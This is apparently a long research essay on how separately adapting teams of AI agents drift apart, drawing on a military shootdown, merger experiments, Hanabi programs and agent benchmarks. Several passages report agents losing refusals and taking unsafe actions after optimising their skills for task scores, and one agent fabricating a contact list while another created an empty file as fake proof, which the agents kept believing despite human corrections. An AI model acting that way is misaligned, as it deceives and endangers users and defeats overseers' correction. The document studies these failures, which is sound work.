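The most direct test of local adaptation is *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five models skills for ordinary tasks and had another model revise the skills for 100 steps on two benchmarks. They used only ordinary tasks to provide feedback and to choose among revisions. Success on such tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. The researchers also gave the agents harmful requests, which had played no part in the revisions. The share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action rose by 4.9 points, and it was higher at the end than at the start for every model on both benchmarks.

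The skills contained no harmful instructions. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone. When given a general guide to household tasks, it put the phone in the microwave and turned it on, even though it had recognized the danger. Refusing never helps with an ordinary task, so a score based on ordinary tasks doesn't reward preserving the tendency to refuse.

Shao and colleagues found larger changes in two other experiments. In the first, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved a summary of its strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the bug fixing, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. Adding an instruction to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to only 66.9%.

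In the second, an automated search spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming problems, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three solutions independently and combined them into one answer, which would have given a person inspecting it little reason to worry. But the combining step favored detailed solutions, and when the request was for malicious code, the more detailed solution was often the more harmful one.

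*SEABench* has a better comparison group but a less representative sample. Das and colleagues paired each agent that could revise itself with an identical one that could not. The self-revising agents completed 47.2% of the later test tasks, against 35.7% for the fixed agents. They also failed on safety in 43.9% of the tests, while the fixed agents never did. This safety comparison overstates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the fixed agent was safe and the self-revising one was not. Across all the tasks tried in that search, the self-revising agents failed on safety 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24%). That 8-point gap is a better estimate of the difference, although it too comes from a search for failures.

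*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can carry unsafe procedures from one task to the next through saved skills alone. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library. In all 21 combinations of agent and revision method, the agents saved unsafe steps, and in 15 the harm reappeared in later, benign tasks. However, the researchers had deliberately included malicious tasks among the earlier ones, so the agents were partly learning from an attacker and not just adapting to their work.

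Together these experiments are good evidence that agents lose behavior that their score does not reward, even when nobody wants them to. They are weaker evidence about practical drift, because the agents mostly lost caution toward harmful or sensitive requests. None of the experiments tested whether agents drop a step that only another team needs, such as changing to a shared radio frequency. They probably would, because the score does not reward that step either. But refusal may be unusually easy to lose, because instructions to get things done conflict directly with refusing, and don't conflict in the same way with sending a colleague a short notice.

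Agents are also not always good at revising their own instructions. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills, and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with carefully prepared ones. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), self-written skills helped, but less than human-written ones. If self-written instructions are often poor, people may not trust agents to maintain them unsupervised, which would slow any drift. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that testing revisions and keeping the best ones can overcome the problem, at least for what the tests measure.

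### An agent that saves nothing

An agent does not have to revise its own procedures. Suppose its model stays fixed, and it rereads the official procedure before every task and saves nothing afterwards. It may still skip a step occasionally, because language models choose their words partly at random. But if it skips the step on 1% of runs at first, it will still skip it on 1% of runs after a thousand tasks. If an agent instead revises its instructions, and each revision has a 1% chance of deleting the step for good, there is a 63% chance that the step will be gone after 100 revisions (1 − 0.99^100).

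Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, provide evidence that saved experience itself makes agents less safe. They tested agents with fixed models that saved experience from harmless tasks. On one set of harmful web tasks, the average success rate across five models rose from 41.2% before the agents had any experience to 53.4% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with general instructions of the same length, the rate was 42.6%, so longer prompts were not the main cause of the increase. In the household version of the experiment, none of the seven models they followed over time returned to its original level of safety.

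An agent that saves nothing is therefore an exception to the first condition, and it is fairly easy to build. It doesn't accumulate local adaptations, so Snook's theory gives no reason to expect its practice to drift steadily from the official procedure. This is a larger difference from human organizations than the absence of tiredness or pride, because a helicopter crew could not have forgotten three years of flights to Zakhu and read the Airspace Control Order afresh each morning.

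But rereading protects only against changes the agent itself would make. An agent that reread the Army's version of the daily order every morning would still have sent the wrong Mode I code. A person can also change one team's official procedure without telling the others. An agent with no memory feature may still read code, tickets or documents that earlier agents left behind and copy what they did, so experience can be saved in places where nobody thinks of it as instructions.

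The main argument against building agents with fixed procedures is that they don't improve. Das and colleagues' fixed agents had a task completion rate about 12 percentage points lower than the self-revising ones. A company that compares agents by how many tasks they complete will tend to choose the kind that saves what it learns.

### How common saved instructions are

Saved instructions are already very common in software development. *GitSkills* (2026), a collection gathered in July 2026, contains 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only about half have distinct contents, because developers copy skills from one project to another.

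Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for two standard instruction files in 22,854 popular and active repositories and found at least one in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. People or agents had later edited 81.8% of these sets of instructions. Of the recorded changes, 24.5% carried a sign that an AI agent had been involved. The agents' true share could be higher or lower, since many tools leave no such sign, and a sign does not show which words the agent wrote or whether a person asked for them.

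Zarzycki also found that 74% of the directives in these files include no reason. An agent shortening its instructions can see how much work a step takes, but has to guess whom the step protects if the file doesn't include that information.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 40% of 7,959 sampled skill files had changed since their creation, typically with less than three days between versions. Of the 2,608 files whose text differed between the first and last version, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. AI agents or other automated programs had signed 37.6% of the changes to skill files, slightly less than their share of other changes to the same projects.

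When Wang and colleagues gave eight models requests to which a deleted rule would have applied, the models followed the rule 27 to 33 percentage points less often than when it was in the skill file. The effect is probably smaller in actual use, because agents normally open a skill file only when they decide they need it. Under those conditions, the effect of adding a rule was about half as large.

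In the same data, 60% of the revised files had become longer and only 24% shorter, which is evidence against the idea that agents gradually strip down their instructions. Wang and colleagues report that *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 instruction files, found a similar pattern, with files changing mostly through frequent small additions. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) reports that signs of poor quality become more common as skills evolve. The growth in these files looks more like the organizations that add a check after every incident than like the AWACS crews who dropped a step. But two teams' instructions can still become incompatible as they grow, because a new rule can conflict with another team's practice as easily as a missing one can.

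Most of these edits probably came from people, or from agents working at a person's request, rather than from an automatic loop with a score. Such loops do exist outside the laboratory, both in Zep's product and in Hermes, an agent that Mao and colleagues tested, whose built-in background review writes new skills. The public counts of skill files do not show how many deployed agents revise their instructions without anyone's approval.

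## What happens when separately formed conventions meet

If two teams' instructions have diverged, how much that matters depends on what happens when the teams suddenly have to rely on each other. Researchers have tested this by joining separately formed groups, first of people and later of programs that learn to play games. The evidence on AI agents is less direct.

### A merger in the laboratory

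Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, paid students to work in pairs called "firms". Both members of a firm had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, learned which eight pictures to select and in what order, and had to describe them so the other, the employee, could pick them out. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

The pictures had no obvious names, so each pair invented some. One pair first described a picture in several sentences, mentioning two men in ties, a woman with short blond hair and some charts on computer screens. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". The average round took 249 seconds at the start and 48 seconds in round 20.

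The experimenters then merged the firms two at a time. A manager from one firm described the pictures to two employees at once, one from each of the old firms. In the first round after the merger, the average time rose to 130 seconds. All 11 mergers slowed the work. Groups that had three members from the beginning were as fast as pairs, so the extra listener did not cause the slowdown. Even the employee from the manager's own firm needed 114 seconds, probably because she had to listen to explanations meant for the newcomer. The groups recovered much of their speed. In the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, they averaged 61 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before it.

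Before the merger, the participants had forecast the average time for those ten rounds. They could study both firms' complete records, and one of them would win up to $10 for an accurate forecast. The average time rose from 52 seconds before the merger to 86 after it, while the average forecast was 69, so they had foreseen about half of the slowdown. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic. The records showed how fast each firm worked but not the private names it used, and only those names determined how well the firms would work together.

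The participants also tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale, employees from the acquired firm rated their old manager's ability 6.7 and their new manager's 4.8. Employees from the acquiring firm rated the newcomer below their own manager, even though they recognized that the newcomer had the harder job. Some of the other differences were too small to mean much in a sample of 11 mergers.

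The merger was easier to handle than most real cases in which groups suddenly come to depend on each other. Everyone knew it was happening and could ask questions, and unfamiliar names were easy to notice. When a manager said "coffee mugs" for a picture that the newcomer's firm had called "cupboard in back", the newcomer could tell that something was unclear, and sorting it out took close to a minute. The F-15 pilots, by contrast, thought they knew what a missing IFF reply meant, and they were wrong. A misunderstood signal is more dangerous when both sides think they understand it, because neither sees a reason to ask.

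Optimism and blame are human reactions, but the slowdown itself doesn't seem to need them. Game-playing programs make it possible to check this.

### Programs that play well only with their own partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. The team earns up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and the game ends early after three mistakes. A player can use a turn to give a hint, for example by pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Hints are limited, so good players give them an extra meaning, such as "play this card now".

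Learning programs usually develop these meanings through self-play, in which one program plays every position and keeps whatever raises the score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of a leading program separately, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The versions scored an average of 23.97 when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where each was paired with a version from another training run. In one pairing, the first program gave a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card" and the second took it to mean "play your second card", though either convention would have worked if both had used it.

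Nothing in the rules of Hanabi favors one of these conventions over the other. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simpler game, in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Two programs that trained together will settle on one of the 1-point levers, but a stranger can't know which. If two strangers each choose among the nine at random, they earn about 0.11 points on average. They do much better if both choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can identify without having met.

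Their training method, Other-Play, is designed to find choices of this kind. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), the expected score when the two players use strategies π¹ and π². Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping red with blue. A convention that depends on one color then stops improving the score, because the partner may be using a different color for it. The researchers also tried adding a training task in which the program predicts whether a card is playable.

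| Training method | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if you compare only the scores in the middle column. The programs had no pride, fatigue or rivalry, so their low scores with unfamiliar partners are strong evidence that private conventions alone can ruin cooperation. The scores are weaker evidence about drift, because these programs never shared a procedure to drift from. A program can also still invent a private rule that survives relabeling. One used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

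*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play programs scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with strangers. Programs trained to use no conventions scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 with strangers, so they gave up 3.46 points with familiar partners to gain 3.05 with strangers. This trade raises the average score only if more than 53% of games are with strangers. If only 1 game in 20 is with strangers, a point lost with a stranger has to matter more than 21 times as much as a point lost with a familiar partner for the trade to be worthwhile. A team that rarely works with strangers and counts every task equally will therefore keep its private conventions, even if a failure with another team would be fairly serious.

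Language models seem to do better with strangers than these older programs, although they play worse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best scored around 15 to 18 points, while experienced human players get about 18 to 23. In a version of the game where the models had to keep their own notes, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, with no collapse like the one in 2020.

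Ramesh and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it covers one pair of models. A likely reason is that language models learn from much of the same text, including human discussions of strategy, so they start with similar ideas about what a hint means. But they also started each game fresh and couldn't build up private conventions over hundreds of games, as the older programs did, so the result shows how well the models cooperate before any drift. Even then, models given the same instructions sometimes played differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives, whereas Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing any.

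### Software that accepts other software's mistakes

Internet protocols do start from a shared procedure, a written set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Thousands of organizations write software to follow these rules. For decades, many programmers followed advice from Jon Postel, one of the internet's early engineers, to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. If a message arrived with a small fault, the receiving program would process it according to its most likely meaning.

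*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413, describes the long-term harm of tolerating faulty messages. When receiving programs accept a slightly faulty message, the sender's developers see everything working and never learn about the fault. Other developers then write software that relies on the faulty form or copies it. In time, a new program that follows the written protocol exactly may be unable to communicate with the established ones, and its developers have to imitate the fault. Thomson and Schinazi call this protocol decay.

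Different conventions can grow out of a small gap in a shared standard. The early standard for JSON, a very common format for exchanging data, recommended that no field name appear twice in the same object, but did not specify what a program should do if one did. If a message sets the number of retries to 3 and later to 5, some programs use the first value, some use the last, and others reject the message. Two programs that handle repeated names differently can exchange millions of ordinary messages before a message with a repeated name exposes the difference.

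The AWACS crews did much the same when they tolerated the helicopters' incorrect Mode I code, so the helicopter crews had no reason to suspect a problem.

People play a large part in protocol decay. Developers introduce the faults, decide which ones to tolerate, and release the changes. They have a motive to tolerate faults, because users tend to blame the program that refuses a message rather than the one that sent it. Protocol decay therefore shows that a mismatch can spread through programs that have no psychology, but it does not show that the programs can change without people. Agents that edit their own instructions could take over the developers' role. They may also hide faults better than ordinary software does, because language models are good at guessing what a badly formed message means.

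### Do separate groups of agents form different conventions?

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether language-model agents form conventions. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Agents earned points when their choices matched and lost points when they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. The whole group settled on one name without central direction.

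The groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. Two groups that never meet may therefore still end up with the same convention. Suppose there are ten possible names. If every name is equally likely to win, two separate groups will match 10% of the time. If one name wins in 80% of groups and the other nine share the rest, they will match about 64% of the time. The 80% figure is invented to illustrate how a shared bias can keep teams compatible by accident.

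The same bias makes agents worse at catching each other's errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The report recommends using a mix of models where agents vote on an answer. That is sensible for voting, but mixing models could also make two teams' private conventions more likely to differ.

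Agreeing on a name is also much easier than running a business process. An agent that revises its deployment instructions responds to its own tools, tasks and scores, so two teams with different work could develop different procedures even if they use the same model.

### Coding agents that misjudge each other's work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of agents misjudging a partner. The researchers gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 software libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's code. The researchers then combined the two sets of changes and tested both features. A person had written a joint solution to prove that the features were compatible.

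Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicting edits, especially if the first message contained a plan, but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failure, the agents had carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

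The researchers read through 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other still acted as if that work did not exist. With only 50 cases, the true share could be between about 29% and 56%. Agents broke promises in another 32%, and poor communication accounted for the remaining 26%.

The 42% covers cases in which agents in *CooperBench* had received the information and failed to use it, so it doesn't measure outdated beliefs like those of the F-15 pilots, whom nobody had told about the helicopters. If anything, this is worse, since it suggests that telling a team about a change may not be enough. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing and acting. In a simulated kitchen, two kinds of agent predicted their partner's next job about equally well,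 but one was better at choosing a job that fitted the prediction.

Adding agents lowered success rates in two other tests. On 46 of the *CooperBench* tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning in simulated physical environments, success fell much less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, declined comparatively little.

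Newer systems have also improved on the original *CooperBench* results. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents turn repeated problems into shared rules. The system solved 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%), compared with 59.1% for the best earlier system of equal partners. These figures can't be compared directly with the original 25%, because Du and colleagues first removed 183 tasks they found to be broken. A fairer comparison used 47 tasks and a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. One agent alone solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic solved 28. The ordinary pair still solved only half as many tasks as one agent, as in the original study, but shared rules seem to have eliminated that loss.

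These tests measure how well agents coordinate when they have not first worked apart and developed their own habits, so they give a baseline for any study of drift. If fresh agents already fail half the time when they work together, a researcher who joins two experienced teams and sees them fail cannot assume that their history caused the failure.

### When agents agree with each other and are wrong

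Reid and colleagues describe "shared-understanding drift", a name that sounds like Snook's "practical drift". Agents in a shared environment keep adapting to one another until their common vocabulary, conventions or records no longer match the facts or what their user asked for. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has.

Their example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event, and OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, more than eight hours per agent, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

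In the shootdown, the helicopter crews were right about how they flew and the fighter pilots were right about what the written order said, but their understandings differed. This happened because the Army and the Air Force had too little contact, and more messages between them would have helped. In the AI Village, the agents agreed on something false. Their problem came from a great deal of contact, and more messages among the four of them mostly spread the mistake. A remedy for one problem could therefore make the other worse.

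| | Practical drift | Shared-understanding drift |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between the parties | Rare | Constant |
| Do they agree with each other? | No, but they assume they do | Yes |
| What exposes the problem | Comparing one team's practice with another's | Comparing the group's beliefs with an outside fact |

Plenty of evidence shows that agents in the same conversation converge too readily. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested could adopt a group's false memory, though the effect did not always last. GPT-5 shifted to the false version in 31.0% of cases in the short term but in only 1.7% later. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in groups of agents. Of the 2,677 records that contained a flawed group decision, 1,913 involved agents agreeing too early. Only 153 involved apparent agreement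 that hid an unresolved conflict, which is the pattern closest to Snook's. But these agents talked to each other throughout, so the low figure is weak evidence about teams that rarely meet.

The two kinds of drift can also occur together. Members of one team may reinforce each other's new reading of a rule, while a second team does the same with a different reading. The AWACS officers all believed the order of entry did not apply to helicopters, and their agreement would have made it harder for any of them to suspect the fighter pilots thought otherwise. Reid and colleagues discuss a version of this between companies, whose agents may attach different meanings to words such as "delivery". A fixed message format does not prevent such misunderstandings, because two agents can fill in the same field correctly and mean different things.

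### An invented example: two teams and an outage

Suppose an online shop runs in 12 regions and uses two teams of agents. The deployment team installs new versions of the shop's software, and the monitoring team raises an alert when something goes wrong. Under the written procedure, after installing a new version in a region, the deployment agents watch the region's error rate for 15 minutes and then post "complete". The monitoring agents mute that region's alerts during the installation and turn them back on when they see "complete".

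Each team revises its own instructions to improve its score. The deployment agents almost never find a problem during the 15-minute watch, so they start posting "complete" as soon as the installation ends, expecting the monitoring team to catch any problem from then on. The monitoring agents find that most alerts just after an installation are false, because restarting the software causes a few harmless errors. They start leaving alerts off for 15 minutes after "complete", expecting the deployment team to have already checked the new version.

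| | Monitoring turns alerts on at "complete" | Monitoring waits another 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment watches before posting "complete" | Both teams check | Deployment checks |
| Deployment posts "complete" at once | Monitoring checks | Nobody checks for 15 minutes |

Each team's change is safe if the other team follows the written procedure, so each team's new instructions would pass a test against a partner that does. The danger arises only when the two changes are combined, and neither team has seen that combination.

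On ordinary days the combination does little harm. The deployment team installs a new version in one region and waits until the next day to install it in the others. If the version is faulty, alerts come back after 15 minutes and the agents undo the installation. Nobody notices that the fault was caught late, because the catch looks normal.

Then a supplier's database fails, and all 12 regions need a fix quickly. At 14:10 the deployment agents install it in the first region and post "complete". By 14:15 they have received no alerts, so they conclude that the fix works and install it in the other 11, but it is overwriting customers' orders. When the first alerts come at 14:25, the fix has run for 15 minutes in one region and 10 minutes in 11 others, or 125 region-minutes of damage, compared with 15 on an ordinary day. If the deployment agents had watched the first region as the procedure required,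 they could have stopped after a minute or two.

The agents treated the absence of an alert as evidence, which was reasonable under the written procedure, so this could happen without impatience or carelessness. The example assumes neither team reads the other's instructions. Agents could read them in seconds, whereas a fighter pilot could hardly have read up on helicopter practice before every flight. But the agents would still need a reason to look, and the *CooperBench* failures suggest they might not act on what they read.

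### How to test it directly

No published experiment appears to have let teams of agents adapt separately and then joined them. *Relic* comes closest. In 60 of its runs, teams of agents created 280 rules that stayed in regular use, mostly about reviewing, testing and releasing software. Du and colleagues also gave rules from one team to new agents on a different project. The new agents passed 34.6% of the tests when they could read the inherited rules, compared with 25.4% without them. So agents develop their own working rules, which can outlast the agents who wrote them. But the new agents had no rules yet that could conflict with the ones they inherited.

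A direct test could use two teams like those in the example. Both would start with the same written procedures and work separately on several hundred tasks, each revising its saved instructions to raise its own score. Meanwhile, a simple program that always follows the written procedures would stand in for the other team. The researchers would then have the two teams work together on tasks that neither could complete alone, with a time limit and at least one irreversible step.

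The most important control is to let only one team adapt. This gives four groups of pairs, one for each cell of the table above. Suppose that joint success is 80% when neither team has adapted, 79% when only the deployment team has, 78% when only the monitoring team has, and 55% when both have. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 77%. The 22-point shortfall would measure the harm from the combination.

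Several other controls would rule out simpler explanations:

- Some pairs should adapt together for the same number of tasks and then swap partners, as in the Hanabi experiments. If they do well with their own partner and badly with a stranger, lack of skill is not the reason.
- The researchers should leave out teams that fail at their own work. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), which pairs game-playing programs that differ in how their designers built them, includes only programs that play well with themselves.
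- Some teams should use the same model and others different ones, to find out whether a shared model keeps conventions compatible.
- The number of joint tasks during the first period should vary, perhaps from none to 1 in 10, to test whether regular contact keeps the teams compatible.

The researchers should measure more than success on joint tasks. Before the teams meet, each should predict its joint score, as Weber and Camerer's students did, and write down the steps it expects the other team to take. The researchers could compare those steps with the written procedure and with what the other team does. They should also count the failures in which both teams reported success, and record how many joint tasks the teams need to recover.

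The experiment would need about 135 separately adapted pairs of teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in joint success from 80% to 65%, with one joint task per pair. Running more tasks with the same few pairs would not be a substitute, because each pair has only one history. That would be an enormous study with people, but it is feasible with agents.

Snook's theory predicts that combining the teams will cause a large loss, and that each team will wrongly trust the other to comply, as it predicts people would. The theory would look much less relevant to agents if the teams asked each other a few questions, noticed the difference and lost almost nothing. Large but compatible changes to both teams' instructions would also count against it. Even a clear result in its favor would not show how common the problem is in real companies, because the experiment deliberately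 keeps the teams apart.

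## Keeping separately refined procedures compatible

A remedy can interrupt practical drift at any of Snook's four stages. Managers can write rules that people have less reason to abandon, track changes as units adapt, test whether the adapted practices are still compatible, or slow events down when units suddenly depend on each other. After the shootdown, the US military did some of each, but most of its changes repaired a particular interface.

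### What changed after the shootdown

Commanders began making changes the next day. According to GAO, they added the helicopters' flight times to the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades so pilots could recognize them from above. They tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and required every aircraft to get spoken confirmation that its Mode IV reply worked before it entered the zone. The air component also got a commander with no other job, whose predecessor had commanded two wings at the same time.

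Other changes took longer. The Air Force had recertified all its AWACS crews by 13 October 1994. The task force finally got an F-15 pilot on its staff, which an air component official told GAO "paid big dividends". Air Combat Command replaced its recognition slides and videos with computer-based training, decided that this did not fully meet its needs, and distributed a better program in January 1996. The plan was to show aircraft from many angles and in all configurations, which should have included Black Hawks with extra fuel tanks.

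| Change | What it repaired | Would it expose a new mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter times in the daily order | Flight details | No |
| New radios | Contact between helicopters and fighters | No |
| Rotor stripes and recognition training | Identification by sight | No |
| Stricter rules for attacking helicopters | The decision to fire | No, but they might allow time to discover one |
| Mode IV check before entry | IFF | Yes, if it affected Mode IV |
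| F-15 pilot on the staff | Liaison with the F-15 squadron | Possibly, if the pilot heard about it |
| Regular oversight of joint task forces | No single interface | Yes, if inspectors compared units |

The flight times alone would probably have prevented this accident, but they would not help if somebody later changed a code and left one unit off the distribution list. The Mode IV check protects against more kinds of failure, because crews use the interface on every flight and can discover a fault before they depend on it. However, an aircraft that replies at the border might still fail to reply from a mountain valley.

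Regular oversight comes closest to addressing the mechanism. In July 1994 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the heads of the major US commands to set up regular oversight for all their joint task forces. A team had already flown with the F-15, Black Hawk and AWACS units in Operation Provide Comfort and made more than 40 recommendations. One inspection was evidently not enough, because a second team visited in October 1995 and made 166 more. Both reports were classified, so the public record does not show whether the second team found new drift or old problems that the first had missed.

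Air Combat Command's review added about 140 recommendations, bringing the total from these three reviews to roughly 350. If many of them became extra steps for crews, they would have created the kind of burden that Snook thought starts the next round of drift.

### Enforced constraints or local adaptation?

Leveson, who attributed the accident to weak control, wants designers to identify hazards, set constraints that prevent them, and check that local changes stay within those constraints. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that when safety conflicts with another goal, saying that safety comes first is not enough, and people will not always put it first unless safeguards require it. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, for example, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline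 for the space station.

One objection, suggested by Snook's cycle, is that people will gradually stop following rules written for the worst case. Resilience engineering, a field of safety research that studies how people keep systems working in unplanned conditions, adds that no design is complete. Operators have to fill the gaps, and their adaptations usually make the system safer. For example, the F-16 squadrons that asked for the helicopters' flight times would have known as little as the F-15 pilots if they had relied only on the official documents.

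Leveson's side can reply that depending on such initiative is dangerous, because it protected only the squadrons that showed it and hid the gap from the task force's commander. A constraint doesn't have to be a long procedure. Dulac and colleagues argue that the most cost-effective safety measures often make a system simpler, and they rank backup safeguards among the least effective. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, tightly limits the handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake in time. Over northern Iraq, a comparable rule might have kept fighters above a certain altitude until the AWACS had accounted for every helicopter. It would have protected the Black Hawks even with their radios on the wrong frequency, though it would also have given low-flying Iraqi aircraft more time.

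Resilience engineers reply that somebody has to know beforehand which interactions are dangerous. Leveson thinks designers can usually predict how the parts of an engineered system will behave together, but her critics doubt it. The altitude rule is easy to think of now, but it may have been harder to think of before the shootdown.

When a unit adapts something that affects only its own work, it sees the results and can correct itself, so there is a good case for leaving it alone. Leveson's case for enforcement is much stronger when the harm falls on another unit, because the unit that made the change doesn't get that feedback. A sensible policy would therefore control the few things that other units rely on, such as a frequency or a code, and leave the rest to local judgment. But units don't always know what others rely on; the AWACS controllers thought that skipping the helicopters' handover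 affected only their own work.

With AI agents, a separate program can enforce some of these constraints by checking each action. Because the agents cannot edit the program, its rules will not disappear in a revision, as rules in their saved instructions can. People can still switch the program off if it becomes a nuisance, and a rule can remain in force after it is no longer needed.

### One shared procedure with a version history

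The earliest point to interrupt drift between agent teams is the engineered stage, when teams start to depart from the written procedure. To interrupt it there, every team would load the shared steps from one place and propose changes instead of editing its own copy. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes such a system, in which each change to a skill is snapshotted, compared with the old version, reviewed and released. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), agents load only the newest version of a skill, while older versions stay on disk for inspection. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) argues that a system that changes skills automatically must also audit those changes automatically.

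In 1994 the Army and the Air Force received different texts of the same daily order, so a version number would not have been enough. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a document's contents, and two texts that differ by one code will have different fingerprints. If each crew had reported the fingerprint of its copy every morning, somebody could have noticed the missing Mode I code on the first day.

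These are designs, and the evidence on current habits is discouraging. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) studied 2,462 skills that software projects had copied from a public registry. About three quarters were almost identical to the original at adoption. Of the 1,295 copies left unedited after adoption, 40.2% had missed at least one update to the original. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62.3% of the copies had changed independently instead of incorporating the update.

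Most of this divergence is probably harmless, since the projects may never work together. Gao and colleagues also found that only 4% to 7% of the edited skills in their samples had changes to the instructions for delegating work to other skills or agents. But a team can alter a handoff without editing the handoff instruction. In the invented example of the online shop, the deployment agents still posted "complete" after every installation, but the work that "complete" referred to had changed.

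Sharing a procedure slows improvement, because a team with a useful change has to wait for a review. A faulty version also reaches every team at once. And if the shared procedure is written for the worst conditions any team might face, each team has a reason to keep private notes on how to get around it.

### Notice before a change

A team can also be free to adapt its procedures if it first tells the teams that depend on them. To do this, it needs a list of who depends on what. *SkillOps* (2026) proposes maintaining such a list automatically by recording a link wherever one skill's output fits another's input.

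Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested how much a notice helps. In their example of the problem, one agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping copies of prices in memory, and another adds a way to update many prices in the database at once. Each change works alone, but together they leave the shop quoting 100 for an item whose price has fallen to 80.

In the main experiment, a script changed one of 12 functions in Django, a popular framework for building websites, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate description of the finished change, 82% of the runs succeeded.

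The failure rate doesn't measure how often ordinary changes conflict, because the researchers designed these changes to break things. They also tested 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted, and only one of the 834 runs failed because of the combination. Xia and colleagues think development and review had probably already made these changes compatible. If so, ordinary review works quite well when the reviewers can see both changes.

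Giving notice of changes seems to help much less when both teams are making them at the same time. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents separate requests that called for conflicting changes to the same code, but that a careful design could satisfy together. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 62% of the tasks.

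| How two agents worked | Joint success | Cost relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
| At the same time, each told that the other existed | 26% | 1.14 |
| At the same time, with the best message system | 32% | 2.23 |
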